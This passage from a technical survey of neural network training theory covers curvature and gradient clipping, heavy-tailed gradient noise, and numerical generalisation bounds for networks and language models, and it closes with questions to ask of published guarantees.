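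*Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026) tracks curvature in Transformers with billions of parameters. The models were trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of its gradient's size, so the relevant curvature is rescaled in the same way. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, the limit on this rescaled curvature is about $38/\eta$.

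The method finds the largest curvature by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix of second derivatives. Each multiplication takes about two backward passes and doesn't require forming the matrix. Because the direction of largest curvature changes slowly, the method starts from the previous step's direction and needs fewer than five multiplications. Spikes in the loss coincided with surges in curvature, and deeper networks had higher curvature. Switching on layers gradually, so that the network was shallow while the step size was increasing, reduced these instabilities.

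### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

The SGD step count of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ holds under the assumption that the gradient noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$. In 2019, Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban challenged this assumption. They fitted a family of distributions to the gradient noise of image classifiers and estimated tails so heavy that the variance would be infinite.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama objected that this test pooled the noise of different weights. Pooling can produce heavy tails even when the noise on each weight has none. Suppose the noise on every weight is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of the weights and 100 for the rest. The pooled values have a standard deviation of about 10, and 0.6% of them lie more than five standard deviations from zero. That is about 10,000 times the share under a normal distribution. Xie and colleagues argued that the noise on a single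 weight, measured across many batches, is close to normal.

Whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed also depends on the task. In 2020, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues compared whole gradients across batches and found heavy tails in BERT, a Transformer language model, but nearly normal noise in an image classifier. A finite training set has only finitely many possible batches, so the variance at fixed weights cannot be infinite. Heavy tails still matter in practice if rare gradients make $\sigma^2$ so large that the bound on the number of steps is useless.

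Heavy-tailed gradient noise was also a candidate explanation for why Adam outperforms SGD on Transformers. In 2023, Kunstner and colleagues trained on full batches, which removes the noise, and Adam kept its advantage, so something else must cause most of it.

### Gradient clipping

Clipping addresses both problems, because it limits how far one step can move the weights:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\min\Big(1,\frac{c}{\|g_t\|}\Big)g_t,$$

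where $g_t$ is the gradient, possibly noisy, and $c$ is the threshold. No step is longer than $\eta c$.

For exact gradients, Zhang and colleagues' clipping theorem uses $\eta=1/(10L_0)$ and a threshold equal to the smaller of $10L_0$ and $L_0/L_1$. The steps are then so short that the gradient cannot grow much along the way, which bounds the curvature too and restores a version of the descent lemma. While the gradient is longer than $L_0/L_1$, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed amount. After that, each step lowers it by at least $\epsilon^2/(20L_0)$. The total number of steps to reach a gradient of length $\epsilon$ is at most

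$$\frac{20L_0\Delta}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{20\max(1,L_1^2)\,\Delta}{L_0},$$

where $\Delta$ is again the initial excess loss. With a fixed step size, some functions in the class require order $L_1M\Delta/(\epsilon^2\log M)$ steps, where $M$ is the largest gradient at any point with a loss no higher than the initial one. A bad starting point makes $M$ large, but it affects the clipped bound only through $\Delta$.

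On the W-shaped loss, starting from $w=20$, the theorem's settings are $\eta=0.01$ and $c=5$. Clipped descent moves 0.05 per step until near the minimum and reaches a gradient of 0.1 after about 410 steps. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of $1/4{,}796$, the value suggested by the curvature at the start, takes about 2,200 steps. The theorem guarantees only that clipping reaches this gradient within about three billion steps, so it helps more in explaining which method is faster than in explaining by how much.

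In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, clipping trained the language model fastest and reached the lowest validation loss. On CIFAR10 it matched the test accuracy of SGD with momentum. Their theorem for noisy gradients gives a bound of order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps but assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size, which rules out heavy tails. They also compare only upper bounds, so they do not prove that clipping is faster than SGD in the noisy case.

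Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues studied heavy-tailed noise separately. If the noise has a finite moment of order $r$, with $1<r\le2$, clipping with a suitable threshold needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-(3r-2)/(r-1)}$ steps. This is $\epsilon^{-4}$ for $r=2$ and $\epsilon^{-5}$ for $r=1.5$.

The threshold must rise with the number of steps because clipping introduces a bias. Suppose a gradient is $-1$ with probability 0.8 and $9$ with probability 0.2, so its mean is $1$. Clipping at 1 makes the mean $-0.6$, and SGD then moves uphill on average. A threshold of 5 gives a mean of 0.2, which has the right sign but is too small. In 2023, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich proved that with a fixed threshold $c$, this bias can stall clipped SGD at a gradient norm of order $\min(\sigma,\sigma^2/c)$, however long it runs and however small its steps are. A truncated loss involves the same trade-off.

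Recent theoretical work aims to remove the need to know the constants. The method in *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for $(L_0,L_1)$-smooth Problems* (2026) keeps a region of candidate pairs $(L_0,L_1)$ and updates it during training, provably without discarding any valid pair from the initial region. Riabinin and colleagues prove that their layer-wise method reduces the gradient at a rate of order $T^{-1/4}$ with noisy gradients, which again means order $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps. For convex losses, *Linear Convergence Rate in Convex Setup is Possible!* (2024) derives much faster rates for several variants of gradient descent.

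### Computing a bound for a trained network

Testing a generalisation bound requires choosing a loss with a known range, measuring the empirical loss and the norms in the formula, and including every constant and the failure probability. A bound of 1 or more on an error rate is vacuous.

Lei and Xie give an older bound in a form that is easy to evaluate. It uses the ordinary path norm $\kappa_s=\sum_j|v_j|\|w_j\|$ of a two-layer ReLU network, without subtracting the initial weights. For inputs of length 1, the gap is at most

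$$\frac{4(\kappa_s+1)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2(\kappa_s+1)(\kappa_s+2)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

The loss is 1 if the network's output has the wrong sign, is 0 if the output has the right sign and size at least 1, and falls linearly in between. It is never below the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on it also bounds the error rate.

For Lei and Xie's 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, with $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the gap is 0.45 at a path norm of 10 and reaches 1 at a path norm of about 26. The common initialisation for ReLU layers gives a path norm of about $1.6\sqrt m$, so a network of 1,024 neurons starts at about 51. Its bound is therefore 1.9 before training, when the true gap is zero on average. Lei and Xie's own bound avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the initial weights.

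A held-out test set still estimates the error far better than a generalisation bound does. With 2,000 unused examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the underestimate to 0.034 with probability 0.99, for any network. A generalisation bound is worth computing because it can connect the error to some property of training, so it is important to check whether that property varies with the error.

### Do the measures follow the true gap?

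A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gap. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied settings such as width, depth, step size and weight decay, trained every network to the same training loss, and compared about 40 measures with the actual gaps.

Measures of sharpness, which record how much the weights can change before the training loss rises, predicted the generalisation gap best. Several measures based on weight norms were misleading, because they tended to be larger for networks with smaller gaps. This agrees with Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiment, where norm-based bounds grew with the sample size while the test error fell.

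A measure that is right about width but wrong about the step size can do well on average over many networks and still not explain generalisation. Later in 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether each measure correctly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink for every kind of change in the settings. Every measure they tested failed in some settings.

Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that part of this failure is unavoidable for bounds that depend only on the training set and the trained network. The same network may fit the same 1,000 examples under two different data distributions, yet label every new input correctly under the first and do no better than guessing under the second. Such a bound has the same value in both cases, so if it is valid in the second, it is far too high in the first. Their theorem makes this precise for classes too rich to learn from $n$ examples,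 which is what they mean by "overparameterised".

A related trade-off applies to bounds that also depend on the training algorithm. If an algorithm learns certain distributions well, no such bound for it can be tight on every distribution. A tight bound therefore has to assume something about the data, such as a margin or a narrow target network.

### Bounds with usable values

Dziugaite and Roy obtained some of the first non-vacuous bounds for overparameterised networks in 2017. They trained a network of 600 hidden neurons and about 471,000 parameters to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then added normal noise to every weight and adjusted the weights and noise levels to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. If $Q$ is the resulting distribution of networks and $P$ a distribution fixed in advance, the bound is

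$$\hat R(Q)\ln\frac{\hat R(Q)}{R(Q)}+(1-\hat R(Q))\ln\frac{1-\hat R(Q)}{1-R(Q)}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat R(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ are the average training and population errors of networks drawn from $Q$.

The divergence was 5,144 and $n$ was 55,000, so the right-hand side is about 0.094. With a training error of 0.028, this gives a population error of at most 0.161. The noisy networks' test error was 0.034. With random labels the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it must. The bound does not apply to the original network without noise, which had a test error of 0.018.

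Compression gives another route. If a network can be stored in $C$ bits, in a code fixed before seeing the data, a weighted version of the argument for finite classes bounds the gap by

$$b\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 13,007 examples and $b=1$, the bound is below 1 only if the whole network fits into about 37,500 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes. Lei and Xie's largest network takes up about a gigabyte at 32 bits per weight, and its bound is 478.

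Language models have far more data. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues trained models under constraints that made them highly compressible and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to almost a billion parameters. They first had to limit the loss, which is otherwise unbounded because a model may give the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability close to zero. They did this by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a weight of 0.1 on the uniform distribution, the loss is at most about 18.9 bits. Unlike capping the loss in the proof, this changes the model, so the bound applies to the modified model.

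Tokens in the same document are not independent, so these first bounds counted each document as one example. Suppose the compressed model takes 8 million bits and is trained on 9 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Counting documents bounds the gap at 10.5 bits per token, which is close to useless because uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits. If each token could count as a separate example, the bound would be 0.33 bits.

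A second paper by Lotfi and colleagues in 2024 does count tokens, using an extension of Hoeffding's inequality similar to the one used in online-to-batch conversion. It obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed models with up to 70 billion parameters. The guarantee is weaker, because it covers new tokens drawn after the contexts in the training text but does not directly cover new documents. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues added a dependence on the variance of the loss, as in Bernstein's inequality, and found that their bound on the generalisation gap shrank as model and dataset grew together.

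| Bound | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Lei and Xie | The trained two-layer network itself, with a capped loss |
| Dziugaite and Roy | A network drawn at random around the trained one |
| Lotfi and colleagues, by document | A compressed language model with smoothed predictions, on new documents |
| Lotfi and colleagues, by token | A compressed language model, on new tokens after training contexts |

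These bounds are computed from a trained network and its measured training loss. None of them predicts the result of training, so they replace only the statistical half of a full guarantee.

### Proposals for a general theory

Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that networks generalise when the gradients of different examples agree. One way to test this is to replace the average gradient with the median of each coordinate, which removes directions that appear in only a few examples' gradients. In their toy problem with four training examples, the median keeps only the shared feature. The model then predicts exactly $-1$ for the unseen example on the real data, instead of $-0.8$, and learns nothing on the random data. They also measured gradient agreement in common image classifiers and found that it differs greatly between real and random data.

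*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) develops a related idea using the neural tangent kernel, which is allowed to change during training. It treats the errors on all training examples as one vector. The components of this vector shrink during training in some directions but never in others, which the paper calls the reservoir. Errors in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction, because they never contribute to a weight update.

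For squared loss, they also prove that the change in the test outputs is a fixed linear function of the change in the training outputs. In one experiment, the kernel drifted by up to 4.8 times its initial size, which is far outside the kernel regime. The predicted and actual changes in the test outputs had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165.

These results describe a training run only after it has finished, because finding the linear function requires following the kernel to the end. The reservoir is also of limited use for fitted noise. If a network fits every noisy label exactly, no error remains, so none of the noise was in a direction that training left untouched. Litman and Guo need further arguments for this case. One is that under SGD the sum of consistent gradients grows in proportion to the training time $T$, while the sum of random ones grows only like $\sqrt T$.

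Their theory leads to a simple training rule. With batches of $b$ examples, update a weight only if the square of its average gradient exceeds the variance across examples divided by $b-1$. For batches of 64, the average must be at least 0.126 standard deviations from zero. They tested versions of this rule against AdamW, a standard variant of Adam:

- On a modular division task, where networks usually memorise long before they generalise, the rule reached 95% held-out accuracy after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450.
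- A network that solves a differential equation from noisy initial data reached the target error in 2.4 times fewer steps.
- When they fine-tuned a small language model on preference data with 30% of the preferences reversed, accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.641.

The tests support the training rule in settings with noise or memorisation. They are weaker evidence for the whole theory, because other accounts, including Chatterjee and Zielinski's, would also give a reason to ignore gradients on which examples disagree.

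*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) divides the input space into cells around the training inputs. It splits the population error into three parts: how well the training data represent the target in each cell, how well the network fits those data, and how much its output varies within a cell. In this account, generalisation is delayed when the network fits the training data before its variation within cells falls. The paper is purely theoretical and covers a broad family of residual networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay.

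Its convergence theorem does not give a running time. Step $s$ multiplies the regularised loss by at most $1-c\mu_s$, where $\mu_s$ is positive but may be arbitrarily small. For example, if $c\mu_s$ were $1/s^2$ from the second step on, the bound would never fall below half its initial value. A polynomial guarantee needs a lower limit on $\mu_s$, which the kernel-regime proofs obtain from the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix.

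### Questions to ask of a published guarantee

- Does it cover the final weights, a random step, an average, a noisy or compressed copy, or an exact minimiser that SGD might not find?
- Does it bound the original loss or a capped one, and if the loss is capped, what controls the part above the cap?
- Does "overparameterised" mean more parameters than samples, more neurons than the target, or a width so large that the kernel hardly changes?
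- Do the smoothness constants hold along the whole path at the step size that people use, or does training reach the edge of stability?
- Does the probability refer to the training set, the initial weights, the random choices of SGD, or all three?
- What is the numerical value with all constants included, and how does it compare with guessing and with a held-out test?
- What does the bound become on random labels, and does it shrink when the training set grows?
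- Which quantities, such as a margin or the best achievable loss, must one know before training?
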